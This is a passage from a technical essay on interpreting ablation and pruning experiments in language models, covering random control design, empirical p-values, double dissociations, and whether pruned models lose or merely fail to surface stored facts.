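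*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* includes a simpler version of this control. Besides removing heads, the researchers added a fixed vector to the stream to make a model's speech more or less like a patient's, and they checked some of these changes against random vectors of the same length. But in a stream with many entries, a random vector is almost at right angles to any particular direction the network uses. With 768 entries, the typical cosine similarity is only 0.036. A random vector may therefore do little harm because it barely affects those directions, which makes it a weaker control than an equally large change produced by deleting real weights.

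Matching the control more closely to the targeted heads also changes what the comparison tests. Suppose some heads matter for maths because their outputs are unusually large. Deleting them would do far more harm than deleting average heads, but might do no more harm than deleting other heads with equally large outputs. Both results would be correct, so a report needs to state which properties the control matched.

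### A harmless control is easy to beat

If most parts of a network can be removed without visible effect, nearly every random control will be harmless, and a chosen set can do more damage even if only one of its parts is useful. A random five of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B has only about a 1% chance of including either of the two main maths heads. In one run, switching off the first chosen head lowered GSM8K accuracy by 28.1 points, and switching off all five lowered it by 48.4. That head and four useless ones would therefore have done much more damage than the random controls, which lowered accuracy by an average of 6.0 points.

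The control therefore provides almost no evidence about the other four heads. A researcher could test them by including the first head in every random set and drawing the other four at random. If the original four were a better choice than random heads, deleting the chosen five should still do more harm than deleting most of these sets.

Niu's wrong-expert control has the same weakness, since suppressing an expert that the router would not have selected cannot change the answer. The problem is worse in larger models. Roll and colleagues could remove part of a single layer from a model with 7 billion parameters without detectable symptoms, so a random control of that kind would almost always be harmless.

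Some researchers draw the random sets only from parameters that their method ranked as unimportant, which favours the target even more. For example, a model might have 1,000 heads, of which 100 matter for a task, and removing each of those 100 might lower the score by one point. If 10 of the 20 heads that a method ranks highest matter, removing those 20 lowers the score by 10 points. The lower half of the ranking contains only 10 of the 100 heads that matter.

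| Where the 20 control heads come from | Average loss | Target's loss compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 heads | 2 points | 5 times as large |
| The 500 lowest-ranked heads | 0.4 points | 25 times as large |

The target is the same in both rows, and it looks five times as impressive in one only because the control is different. The bias can be extreme with weights. When Sun and colleagues deleted the lowest-ranked half of the weights in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. A control drawn from that half would be nearly harmless, whatever target it was compared with.

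Drawing only from low-ranked parts also hides how easily other damage could produce the same result. Bair and colleagues found three heads in the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B that matter for many tasks, and called them universal heads. Switching off one of them lowered GSM8K accuracy by 77 points, almost to zero, and the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning over and over. It also lowered accuracy on general tests. Heads like these would rank near the top of any list based on maths scores alone, so a control drawn from the bottom of that list would never include them. The researcher would not learn that a collapse in maths can come from heads that have no special connection with maths. (Bair and colleagues avoided the mistake of treating them as maths heads by removing them from the target.)

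### How many random draws?

An average over a few random draws can be badly misleading. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied small models that combine ordinary attention with a method of moving information between positions that takes less computation. One of them, Qwen3.5-0.8B, uses ordinary attention in six of its 24 layers and the other method in the remaining 18. Skipping the six attention layers raised its perplexity from 7.6 to 625. Skipping six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average over five draws, 66 times the figure for skipping the attention layers.

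The control's average mostly reflects how often the random draws removed the first layer. One of the five did, and its perplexity was 204,370, which makes the attention layers look unusually easy to do without. The other four draws averaged about 350, lower than the 625 for removing the attention layers. The first layer is one of the 18 that use the less computationally demanding method, so removing the attention layers never affects it, while a random draw of six layers from 24 includes it a quarter of the time. A control that always kept the first layer would have given a very different result.

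Accuracy doesn't help decide between them. Averaged over five tests, it fell from about 48% to 21.0% when the attention layers were removed and to 20.6% when random ones were. Most of these tests are multiple choice, and the model was close to guessing in both cases, so there was little room for a difference. Borobia and colleagues might have seen one if they had removed fewer layers.

An empirical p-value uses the rank of the chosen set among the random ones, so a single enormous value cannot dominate it. If *B* is the number of random draws and *b* is how many of them did at least as much harm as the chosen set, then:

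```
p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)
```

If the choice carried no information, the chosen set would be one more random draw, equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The p-value is the probability that the chosen set would then rank at least as high as it did. Adding one to both numbers includes the chosen set among the draws, so p is never zero.

With three random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, and with five it is 0.17. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws, and 0.001 takes at least 999. A researcher with three draws can still cite a very large gap between the targeted and random deletions, but must assume that further draws would resemble the first three. That assumption would have failed for Qwen3.5-0.8B, where one of the five draws was more severe than the other four suggested.

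To test whether the attention layers are unusually easy to do without, the researcher counts the random draws that did no more harm than removing those layers. Four of the five draws averaged about 350, so at least two must have been below 625. The p-value is therefore at least (2 + 1)/(5 + 1), or 0.5. The five draws provide no evidence for the claim, despite the 66-fold difference in the averages.

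### A worked comparison

This example of a fuller test uses invented numbers. A researcher notices that five of GPT-2's 144 heads attend strongly to the names of countries, and suspects that these heads help it answer questions about capital cities. One head is in layer 5, two are in layer 7, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10.

For the control, the researcher draws 999 random sets, each with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set. There are 114,048 such sets, including the chosen one, and the researcher excludes none for having a low or high rank. The researcher also tests the model on an unrelated task, picking the right verb form ("the keys are", not "the keys is"). The undamaged model scores 90% on both tasks.

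| Heads removed | Drop on capitals | Drop on verb forms |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen five | 30 points | 4 points |
| Random sets, average | 6 points | 5 points |
| Random sets with at least as large a drop as the chosen five | 12 of 999 | 520 of 999 |

For capitals, the p-value is (12 + 1)/1,000, or 0.013. For verb forms, it is 0.521, so the chosen heads are no more important there than randomly chosen ones.

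The 12 random sets that did as much harm on capitals as the chosen heads may have damaged the model in general. To check, the researcher subtracts each set's drop on verb forms from its drop on capitals. The difference is 26 points for the chosen heads, and only three random sets reach that. This gives a p-value of 0.004 for harm specific to capitals.

Suppose that removing the chosen heads had lowered accuracy on verb forms by 28 points instead of 4. The p-value for capitals would still be 0.013, but the difference between the tasks would be only 2 points. If 400 of the random sets had a difference at least that large, the p-value for specific harm would be 0.401. The heads would clearly matter to the model, but there would be no evidence that they matter more for capitals than for verb forms.

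The unrelated task has to be about as easy to damage as the main one. In the margin model from the previous section, a task fails at lower levels of damage when the right answer has a small lead. If the capital questions had much smaller margins than the verb questions, many kinds of general damage would look specific to capitals. Deleting random sets tests for this, and in this example it lowered the two scores by similar amounts, 6 and 5 points. The researcher could also compare the drops on capitals using only the random sets that lowered verb accuracy by about 4 points, as the chosen heads did. This matches the overall damage directly but leaves fewer sets to compare.

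A low p-value supports different conclusions depending on why the researcher chose the heads. In this example, the researcher chose them because they attend to country names, so the result is evidence that this attention helps the model name capitals. If the researcher had instead searched for the heads whose removal did the most harm, the same p-value would show only that the search had worked. The search would also need different questions from the final test, because otherwise some of the apparent harm would come from heads that happened to matter for those questions.

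All 999 random sets come from the same trained network, so the p-value does not account for differences between networks. To find out whether other networks have such heads, the researcher would have to train or obtain those networks and search each one for heads that attend to country names. Deleting the heads in the same positions would not be a fair test, because heads with the same function can be in different positions when a network is trained from a different random start.

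## If one ability fails before another, are the two stored separately?

If a network loses ability A after a researcher deletes 10% of its weights but keeps ability B until 30%, the two abilities may still use the same weights. A could fail first because it tolerates less error than B. Better evidence of separate storage would be one lesion that removes A but spares B, and another that removes B but spares A, although even this pattern has misled people who study brain damage and small networks.

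### Why one ability might fail first

Ability A may need more precision than B. If its right answers have small margins, less noise is enough to overturn them.

It may also need more steps. As with the maths solutions discussed earlier, a small chance of error at each step adds up.

One ability may also fail first because it needs more of a resource that both abilities use. If a computer with 8 GB of memory loses 3 GB, a program that needs 6 GB stops working while one that needs 2 GB keeps running, although both use the same memory.

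### Do recall errors explain the loss of chaining?

LMC, the network with a separate memory that Niu damaged, lost its ability to answer two-hop questions well before it lost single facts. Each two-hop question requires two facts, so some of that loss could come from ordinary recall errors that compound. If deletion did nothing except make the network forget facts, each independently of the others, we would expect:

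```
two-hop accuracy = 80.7% × (recall after deletion / recall before)²
```

| Memory deleted | Recall | Two-hop accuracy, expected | Two-hop accuracy, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 80.5% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 79.1% | 50.7% | 2.0% |
| 75% | 11.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

With 25% of parameters deleted, compounding predicts almost no loss, but LMC lost 28 points. For forgetting alone to cause that loss, the network would have to retrieve each fact correctly only 81% of the time.

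Average recall could hide a larger loss among the facts used in the two-hop questions. Those questions use only the 2,000 set-aside facts, and about 200 of those would be among the 4,000 facts in the recall test. Recall of 99.7% means about 12 wrong answers. Even if all 12 were set-aside facts, recall on that group would be 94%, and the expected two-hop accuracy would be 71%. At 50% deletion, this calculation can't rule out a large loss among the set-aside facts, because the network gets more than 800 facts wrong, which could include every set-aside fact in the test. Those facts could well be the weakest, since they appeared less often in training.

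Compounded recall errors therefore can't explain the fall at 25%, but a single store might if two-hop questions tolerate less error than single-fact questions. In a two-hop question, the second lookup starts from the output of the first, which already contains an error. That error may be too small to change the answer to a single-fact question but large enough to make the next lookup fail.

The margin model from the earlier section gives a rough estimate of the handicap this requires. Recall of 99.7% corresponds to noise at about 16% of the margin. Two-hop accuracy fell to 65% of its original level, which corresponds to noise at about 31% of the margin (with 250 possible answers, as Niu's scoring implies). Half the margin of single facts, or twice the noise, would therefore be enough to explain the drop in chained answers. But the same factor of two predicts 22% accuracy at 50% deletion,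 and Niu measured 2.0%. Either errors grow faster between lookups than this model allows, or the set-aside facts fail first.

Niu's evidence that both kinds of question use the same expert suggests that both rely on a single store of facts. In LMC, then, the two abilities appear to use the same stored facts but fail at different levels of damage.

Recall and chaining are also a poor pair for testing separate storage. A network has to recall facts to chain them, so deleting parameters could hardly destroy recall and leave chaining intact. If only one order of failure is possible, observing that order is not evidence that the two are stored separately.

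### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists have argued about this inference for decades, because they use the effects of brain damage to work out how the healthy mind is organised. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria defines a strong single dissociation as a patient performing very much better on one task than on another. A double dissociation needs a second patient with the opposite pattern.

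His main example is reading. One patient, KT, could read every regular word and every made-up word, but only 47% of irregular words, which break the usual rules of pronunciation. Another patient, WB, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. If KT were the only case, irregular words might just be harder to read. WB's results make that explanation unlikely, and many researchers concluded that the brain has one route for applying pronunciation rules and another for looking up whole words.

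The aphasias described earlier are another example. Broca's patients could not speak but had fairly normal comprehension, while Wernicke's patients understood little (Medler, 2005). Medler also describes what the psychologist Martha Farah called the locality assumption, which links such findings to the idea that the mind consists of separable parts. A dense network fits this assumption poorly because damage to one layer changes the input to all later ones.

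### The resource objection

A double dissociation can also come from one shared resource. Bullinaria credits this warning to the British neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, who discussed it in a 1988 book. If two tasks depend on the resource in different ways, their sensitivity curves can cross. A patient with light damage is then better at the first task, while a patient with heavy damage is better at the second.

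The margin model's figures for equal and mixed margins, given earlier, cross in this way. Suppose a network's facts about rivers have equal margins and its facts about mountains have mixed ones.

| Noise | Rivers | Mountains |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 93% | 70% |
| 4.0 | 18% | 38% |

The first network is better on rivers and the second is better on mountains, although both kinds of fact suffer from the same noise.

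We can recognise this false double dissociation by comparing the networks on each task. The lightly damaged network scores higher on both, with 93% against 18% and 70% against 38%. If damage only reduces one resource, and losing more of it never helps, the network with more left must do at least as well on every task. So a single resource can't explain a result in which each network does better than the other on one task. Bullinaria illustrates this kind of crossing as a strong double dissociation.

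### Undivided networks with opposite deficits

In 1995, Bullinaria and Chater tested whether damage to a single undivided network could produce a strong double dissociation. They concluded that damage to a large enough network could produce only single dissociations. Bullinaria's later simulations show why. He trained a network on "regular" items, which all followed one rule, and "irregular" items, which had random answers. The network had 100 neurons between its inputs and outputs. Some sets of items appeared 20 times as often as others.

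When random connections were removed, the items the network had learned first were usually the last to fail. Practice on one regular item also improves the others, so regular items end training with larger margins. Frequent items do too. The order of failure reflects differences in robustness within one set of weights.

The order can also reverse if the training data change. A 1993 study by Marchman found that irregular verbs survived damage better than regular verbs, apparently contradicting Bullinaria and Chater. But she had shown her network the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as the regular ones. Bullinaria reproduced the reversal by changing how often each kind of item appeared in training, without giving the network a separate place for either kind.

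Very small networks are less predictable. In networks with only 30 hidden neurons, many single connections contributed more to an output than the sum of all the connections did, because other connections cancelled them. Removing one could ruin performance on some items and spare others, and either kind of item could be the one harmed. Most of these effects vanished in larger networks, but Bullinaria warns that this can take tens or hundreds of times as many neurons as the task requires. Size alone may not protect a network from such damage, as the super weights in large language models show.

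Bullinaria also reports an exception to the 1995 conclusion. When regular items are rare and irregular ones are frequent, damage spread throughout an undivided network can cause a strong double dissociation. How fast each kind of item failed depended on whether he removed connections or whole neurons. The argument about a single resource therefore holds only if both lesions are of the same kind.

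*Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) contains the best-known counterexample. Its network read 40 words by converting letters into a meaning and the meaning into sounds. Concrete words such as "chair" had more features of meaning than abstract words such as "truth". A group of "clean-up" neurons adjusted an approximate meaning towards the exact one. Removing connections between the letters and the next layer mostly harmed the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up neurons mostly harmed the reading of concrete ones.

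*Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words have richer meanings, which let them rely more on the clean-up loop and less on the direct connections. Concrete and abstract words each used both parts of the network, but in different proportions. Bullinaria considers the disagreement with Plaut mostly about terminology, because two places that contribute differently could count as modules under a loose enough definition. The disagreement still matters to anyone asking where knowledge is stored, because Plaut's network had no store of abstract words that a researcher could remove.

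Plaut also compared many lesions of equal size and concluded that single cases are risky evidence. A follow-up study, *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, describes how damage to either set of connections in Plaut's networks could leave some networks worse at abstract words and others worse at concrete ones. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in another network with a single mechanism and attributes them to the tails of a bell curve. If a researcher tries enough random masks, a few will harm A much more than B and a few will do the reverse. Presenting one of each as a pair would be like choosing two unusual patients out of hundreds.

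Dissociations in hardware can be misleading in the same way. Chater and Ganis used a simple electrical system to examine what dissociations can reveal about structure in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (1991). In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording simulated the chip from an early home computer, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start three video games. Some removals stopped only one game, but no transistor is dedicated to a particular game. The transistors carry out basic operations such as addition, and a game fails if it needs the missing operation.

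### The case for keeping dissociations

These examples show that a double dissociation does not prove separate storage. It is still evidence for separate storage if it would be much more likely with separate stores than under the alternative explanations.

Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) defended damage studies on similar grounds, arguing that they would remain informative even for networks without clear internal boundaries. They supported this with models of two parts of the spelling process. Chater, one of the critics, accepts that even a single dissociation can be a serious problem for a specific theory. For example, patients like WB, who can no longer read made-up words but can still read most real ones, are hard to explain with some network models of reading. Chater objects to treating double dissociation as a general rule for discovering structure, and would judge each case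 together with other evidence.

Researchers can obtain much of that other evidence in an artificial network because they can restore the network after damaging it, which nobody can do with a patient's brain. They can then damage it somewhere else, repeat this thousands of times, and choose the size and location of every lesion.

### Facts fail before reading from context

Language models show a gap like the one in the 10% and 30% example. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, compared recall of facts from training with in-context learning, in which a model uses information or examples given in its prompt. They pruned two OPT models and two LLaMA models, with 13 to 33 billion parameters, and recorded how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value.

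| Test | What the model has to use | Weights removed at the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, question only | Facts from training | 30% |
| WebQuestions, question only | Facts from training | 40% |
| TriviaQA, with a supporting text | Training or the text | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, with a supporting text | Training or the text | 60% |
| DisentQA, with a false answer in the text | The text | 70% |
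| Sorting numbers with a linear rule | Examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Sorting numbers with a decision tree | Examples in the prompt | 70% |

DisentQA is the clearest of these tests because the model has to give the made-up answer from the text and can't succeed by recalling the true one.

The 5% limit is looser for the sorting tasks. The linear rule has only two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. If a model starts at 80%, a 5% relative fall takes it to 76%, and it loses 13% of its advantage over guessing. On an open question where guessing almost never works, the same limit allows a loss of only about 5% of that advantage. This difference can't explain the result on DisentQA, which has no short list of answers to guess from.

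Jin and colleagues also compared OPT models of different sizes, each trained separately on the same amount of text. Going from 30 to 13 billion parameters lowered recall by more than 5%, but on questions with a supporting text, going down to 6.7 billion lowered accuracy by no more than 5%. These smaller models had not been pruned, so the order of failure is not just a side effect of pruning.

Their own explanation does not require separate stores. They suggest that storing more independent facts takes more parameters, whereas one small set of weights might handle many kinds of in-context learning. Frequency could also contribute. Nearly every training sentence helps a model learn to use context, but a particular fact may appear only a few times, like the rare items in Bullinaria's networks.

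Pruning only the attention layers or only the MLPs of LLaMA-13B came closer to testing separate storage. Removing 60% of the MLP weights reduced recall by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights did. The two kinds of layer were about equally important for in-context learning, so there was no crossed effect, in which attention pruning would have harmed in-context learning more. The MLPs also lost more weights, because they are larger. The result suggests that recall depends more on the MLPs, but it comes from one model and does not show that the two abilities are stored separately.

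### When a low score cannot fall

Martra (2025) reports an even sharper contrast in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, after removing MLP neurons from small Llama 3.2 models, starting with those whose incoming weights had the narrowest range. MMLU tests knowledge with four-option questions, and IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit.

| Model | Neurons removed | MMLU | IFEval |
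|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40% | 31.1% → 26.9% | 10.4% → 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 56.1% → 43.3% | 9.4% → 13.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 40% | 45.6% → 26.1% | 36.4% → 14.6% |

In the first two models, knowledge declined while instruction following held up and even improved. But these models had not been trained to follow instructions and passed only about a tenth of the test before pruning, so they had little ability to lose. The third model had been trained to follow instructions, and it lost more than half its IFEval score. Martra acknowledges that the contrast did not appear in this model, and suggests that pruning removed what the extra training had added but kept a more basic ability to follow instructions. The scores fit that explanation, but they would also fit if both versions were too damaged to score above about 15%.

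Martra also found that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose as MMLU scores fell. When the 3B model had lost 60% of its neurons, its MMLU score had fallen from 56.1% to 25.9%, close to guessing, while its score on the MC2 version of TruthfulQA had risen from 39.2% to 45.7%. Across the seven versions of that model, the correlation between the two scores was −0.86. The correlation was weaker in the 1B model, at −0.68, and not statistically significant.

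The explanation is probably the scoring. MC2 measures how much probability a model gives to all the true answers together. Suppose a question has two true and two false answers, and an intact model believes the misconception:

```
                          true   true   false   false   MC2 score
intact model              10%    20%    40%     30%     30%
model with no preference  25%    25%    25%     25%     50%
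```

The second model gets the better score despite having no knowledge relevant to the question. MC1, which measures only whether the model gives the single best answer the highest probability, hardly changed in Martra's models, going from 23.4% to 23.8% in the 1B model and from 25.0% to 23.9% in the 3B. Martra therefore attributes the rise in MC2 mainly to more evenly spread probabilities. A researcher who looked only at MMLU and MC2 could have concluded that the model stores truthfulness separately from knowledge and that pruning had left truthfulness intact.

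### What random deletion would add

In both studies, the pruning method may have affected which ability failed first. Jin and colleagues mainly used a method that removes weights so that each layer's output changes as little as possible on a small sample of text, and then adjusts the remaining weights. Almost any sample will exercise grammar and the use of context but contain very few of the facts in a trivia test. The method may therefore protect the weights for context better than those for facts.

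Martra's results depend even more on the choice of neurons. He ranked neurons in four ways, used each ranking to remove 10% of them from the 1B model, and measured perplexity on a test of predicting a passage's last word. Perplexity rose from 5.4 to 17.9 with the ranking he adopted, and to between 407 and 1,523 with the other three. None of the four selected neurons at random, so the comparison doesn't show whether the ranking he adopted did unusually little damage or the others did an unusual amount.

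Random deletion selects parameters regardless of whether they support recalling facts or using context. If recall still failed first under many random masks, the selection method could not be the reason. But that would still be a single dissociation, which could occur because recall has smaller margins or needs more parameters.

### Evidence that would favour separate storage

A stronger test would use two targeted lesions and would start by matching the difficulty of the tasks. Here random deletion is useful in another way. A researcher could choose recall questions and context questions that an intact model answers equally well, and keep adjusting the selection until random deletion lowers both scores at the same rate. The two lesions should then remove the same number of weights in the same way, from places that the researcher expects to matter for different abilities. With invented numbers,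 a clear result would be:

| Damage | Recall questions | Context questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Random deletion | 70% | 70% |
| Lesion X | 40% | 85% |
| Lesion Y | 85% | 40% |

A single resource can't explain this result, because neither task is easier to damage in general, and the network scores higher on one task after lesion X than after lesion Y, while the reverse is true of the other task. If lesion Y had instead left recall at 30% and context at 35%, the network would have scored higher on both tasks after lesion X, and Y might only be a more severe form of the same damage.

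The size of the smaller effects matters too. In the table, each lesion lowers the spared ability's score by only 5 points. If the drop were 25 points, both abilities would depend substantially on both sites, as in Plaut's network. The researcher should also report every lesion tried at each site, so that readers can tell a consistent pattern from two chance results.

Finally, the crossing has to recur in separately trained checkpoints, with a new search for the two sites in each one. The researcher should state in advance which lesion should harm which ability. If each checkpoint had a 50% chance of matching the prediction, the probability that all five would match is 1 in 32.

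## Does lost recall mean that the knowledge is gone?

A damaged network can fail to answer a question because the deletion erased the answer, because another answer now scores higher, or because the network can no longer carry out the steps that lead to the answer. An exact-match test gives the same result in all three cases, so failing it doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone. Recall can also survive the loss of a part that normally contributes to it, so it would be a mistake to conclude from a correct answer that the deleted parameters played no role.

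### Erased, outranked or unreached

A fact is erased if the remaining weights hold no information that favours the right answer. It is outranked if the right answer still scores well but another scores higher. It is unreached if the weights that store it could still produce the answer but no longer receive the input they need. Disabling the router in Niu's LMC could leave facts unreached, since the experts stay intact.

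Here are invented probabilities for the capital of Australia:

| State of the fact | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70% | 20% | 6% | 4% |
| Outranked | 35% | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| Erased | 10% | 55% | 25% | 10% |
| Unreached | 10% | 55% | 25% | 10% |

Output probabilities can reveal that the network still recalls a fact but ranks another answer above it. They can't show whether a fact that the network fails to recall was erased or just wasn't reached. One way to find out is to copy a residual stream vector from the intact network into the damaged one. The vector is taken after the intact network has combined "Australia" with "capital" but before it has looked up the answer. If the damaged network then produces "Canberra", the fact survived the deletion. A vector from a later layer might already contain the answer, so the same result wouldn't show that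 the damaged network still stored the fact.

If the network still fails, the fact may have been erased, or the damage may have blocked a later step. Failed tests can be evidence of erasure, but they can't prove it.

### One damaged model, several scores

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, measured how much a pruned model's apparent knowledge depends on the form of the test. They used Wanda, the method of Sun and colleagues described earlier, to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They then asked the pruned model 200 questions in each of nine languages.

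When asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model answered "Around 1427", while the pruned model answered "the 15th century", which was scored as wrong. But the pruned model still ranked the first token of the expected answer third, and it chose the right answer from four options.

This example is weaker than it looks. The year 1427 is in the 15th century, so the new answer is less precise, not false. The first token of "Around 1427" is presumably "Around", and its rank says little about whether the model has the date. The results over all the questions are more useful:

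| Test | Intact | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, taking the most probable token at each step | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| Right answer appears at least once in ten random samples | 57.0% | 56.3% |
| Choice of four options | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| Choice of four options with similar spellings | 85.0% | 82.1% |

The model seems to have lost about a fifth of its answers in the first row but almost none in the second. Ten samples give a model ten chances, so 56.3% overstates how often a user would get the right answer. But the intact model also had ten chances, so the small difference between the columns is still informative.

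Wen and colleagues also followed individual questions that the intact model had answered correctly both in its own words and from the options. After pruning, the model could answer about 27% of these only from the options, ranging from 12% in English to 50% in Bengali. It failed few questions in both formats. If pruning had erased the answers, the model would have guessed the right option about a quarter of the time, so it would have failed three questions in both formats for every one it failed only in its own words.

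For questions that the model could answer only when given the options, the right first token had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936. For questions that the intact model had failed, the right first token had a median rank of 17. We would expect this pattern from the margin model, in which noise raises one of thousands of other tokens above the right answer long before it raises one of the three wrong options above it.

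The same split appeared in Mistral-7B-Instruct (39% of questions) and Phi-3-mini (50%). But the smaller Qwen3 models, which start at 0.6 billion parameters, lost at least as much accuracy on multiple-choice questions as on open ones. In these models, deletion may have erased the correct answers or kept the model from reaching them, rather than pushing other answers above them.

The experiment is a limited test of stored facts because each prompt included the source passage, where the model could read the answer. The results mainly show that pruning made the model worse at producing an answer it could still identify. Finding out whether facts in the weights are outranked in the same way would require repeating the test without the passages. Deleting a random half of the weights would also do far more damage than this pruning did.

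Multiple-choice scores can also credit a network with knowledge it lacks, as the rising TruthfulQA scores of Martra's pruned models did.

### Recovery as evidence of survival

If a repair does not use the tested facts, any recall that returns must come from information that survived the deletion. Retraining on the tested facts, however, could restore recall even in a network that had lost them completely, because the network could learn them again.

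Niu's invented facts would suit such a test because none can be inferred from the others. Suppose that recall falls to 20% after a deletion, and a researcher retrains the damaged network on half of the facts. If recall of the other half rises to 80%, the extra 60 points must come from facts that survived, because the retraining data did not contain them. If it stays at 20%, the test does not prove that the facts are gone, because the retraining may have failed to repair the calculations that retrieve them.

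The simplest way to restore recall is to change the prompt and leave the weights as they are. Wen and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, with a different question and its answer. The gap between the intact and pruned models shrank from 23.5 to 5.5 percentage points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic, but only from 10.0 to 7.5 in Bengali. The example did not contain the tested answers, so the pruned model must have kept much of the ability to produce them. The example may have helped mostly by showing the expected form of the answer.

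Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) repaired pruned models without restoring the deleted weights in *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*. They ran the same text through the intact and pruned models, recorded how each attention head's output differed, and extracted the directions of these differences. They then tuned how far to shift the outputs of selected heads along each direction, and added a freely learned adjustment. The repair adds one fixed vector to each selected head's output, whatever the input.

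For their general repair, they tuned these vectors on Alpaca, a broad collection of instructions and answers. The table shows some of the results for LLaMA-7B after Wanda had removed half of its weights:

| Test | Intact | Pruned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 66.79% | 54.87% | 69.68% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 75.29% | 69.19% | 71.80% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 41.72% | 37.03% | 40.96% |
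| Mean of seven tests | 59.99% | 54.09% | 58.83% |

A vector that is the same for every question cannot supply a different answer to each one. The information that distinguishes the answers must still come from the pruned network, so the recovery on the science questions is evidence that some of the knowledge needed to answer them survived pruning.

However, the mean makes the recovery of knowledge look larger than it was. RTE accounts for about 45% of the total gain, and because it has only two possible answers, a fixed vector can improve the score just by correcting a general bias towards one of them. The repaired model also beat the intact one on RTE, so the tuning did more than undo the effects of pruning. On ARC-Easy, where facts matter more, the repaired model regained less than half of the lost accuracy.

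The repair also drew on the intact model, which still had all the facts. When Feng and colleagues left out the directions and tuned only the free adjustment, mean accuracy reached 57.13%, with nearly two thirds of the gain preserved. However, they had still used the intact model to choose the heads. In a separate experiment, they tuned on 100 examples of the tested task. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge survived, because the examples could have taught the model how to do the task.

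### When the model stops answering properly

Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, looked at what pruned models wrote when they failed. They removed attention heads and MLP neurons from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and tested the pruned model on the GSM8K maths problems. At a pruning ratio of 50%, 27% of its replies were highly repetitive, compared with 0.3% for the intact model. One reply kept adding 3 to someone's age until the sum made no sense.

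A reply like this does not show whether the model could have solved the problem. Salim and colleagues conclude that much of the lost accuracy comes from a failure to respond coherently, not from lost knowledge. If they are right, restoring the model's ability to follow instructions should also restore some of its accuracy in maths.

Their recovery results do not support this for the version that kept the most maths ability. Salim and colleagues had used maths problems to choose which parts of this version to remove. They then trained it further, with a larger model as the teacher:

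| Training after pruning | GSM8K | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 30.9% |
| General instructions | 17.7% | 40.3% |
| Other maths problems | 20.9% | 32.1% |

The intact model scored 72.3% and 76.4%. Training on general instructions improved instruction following by 9 points but did not raise the maths score. Only about 10% of the trained version's replies were repetitive, so most of its wrong answers were coherent. In a version pruned using general text, 51% of replies were repetitive, so repetition could hide much more remaining knowledge.

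The training was brief (1.5 million tokens) and left instruction following far below its original level, so longer training might still recover the maths. But a gain from training on other maths problems would be hard to interpret, because arithmetic, unlike an invented fact, is a skill that a network can relearn from different examples.

### What changes inside the network

Researchers can also look for surviving information in the network's internal vectors. *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, from March 2026, did this with sparse autoencoders in three open models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rebuild each stream vector by adding a few features from a long list. For Google's Gemma 3 1B, the list had 9,216 features, and the autoencoder used 64 at a time.

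The researchers trained one autoencoder on the intact model and another on the pruned model. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature from the other autoencoder were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Rare features survived more often than frequent ones. After they removed the smallest 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. They suggest that frequent features depend on heavily shared weights, and rare ones on more specialised combinations.

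A shared random seed may be a simpler explanation for the pattern. When the researchers trained two autoencoders on the same model with different seeds, only about 1% to 4% of the features matched. The comparisons of intact and pruned models apparently used the same seed for both autoencoders, which would normally give them the same starting weights. Training adjusts rare features less often, so some may match because neither copy moved far from its starting point. Training two autoencoders on the intact model, with the same seed but different text, would show how much of the pattern this explains.

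Survival also did not predict how much a feature affected the model's output. The researchers removed features one at a time and measured the change in next-token probabilities. The average effects of the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst differed by at most 1.2%.

This near equality could partly come from the method. To remove a feature, the researchers replaced the stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which missed about 37% of the variance in the intact Gemma 3 1B. If they compared the altered model with the unmodified one, as their description suggests, both averages include this reconstruction error, which could be much larger than the effect of any single feature. The near equality is still a good reason not to infer importance from survival, but it doesn't show that the two groups matter equally.

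A feature of either kind is different from a fact. A network could keep a feature for capital cities but no longer connect Australia with Canberra. It could also still recall that fact after the directions of its features had changed.

### When recall survives but a contributor is gone

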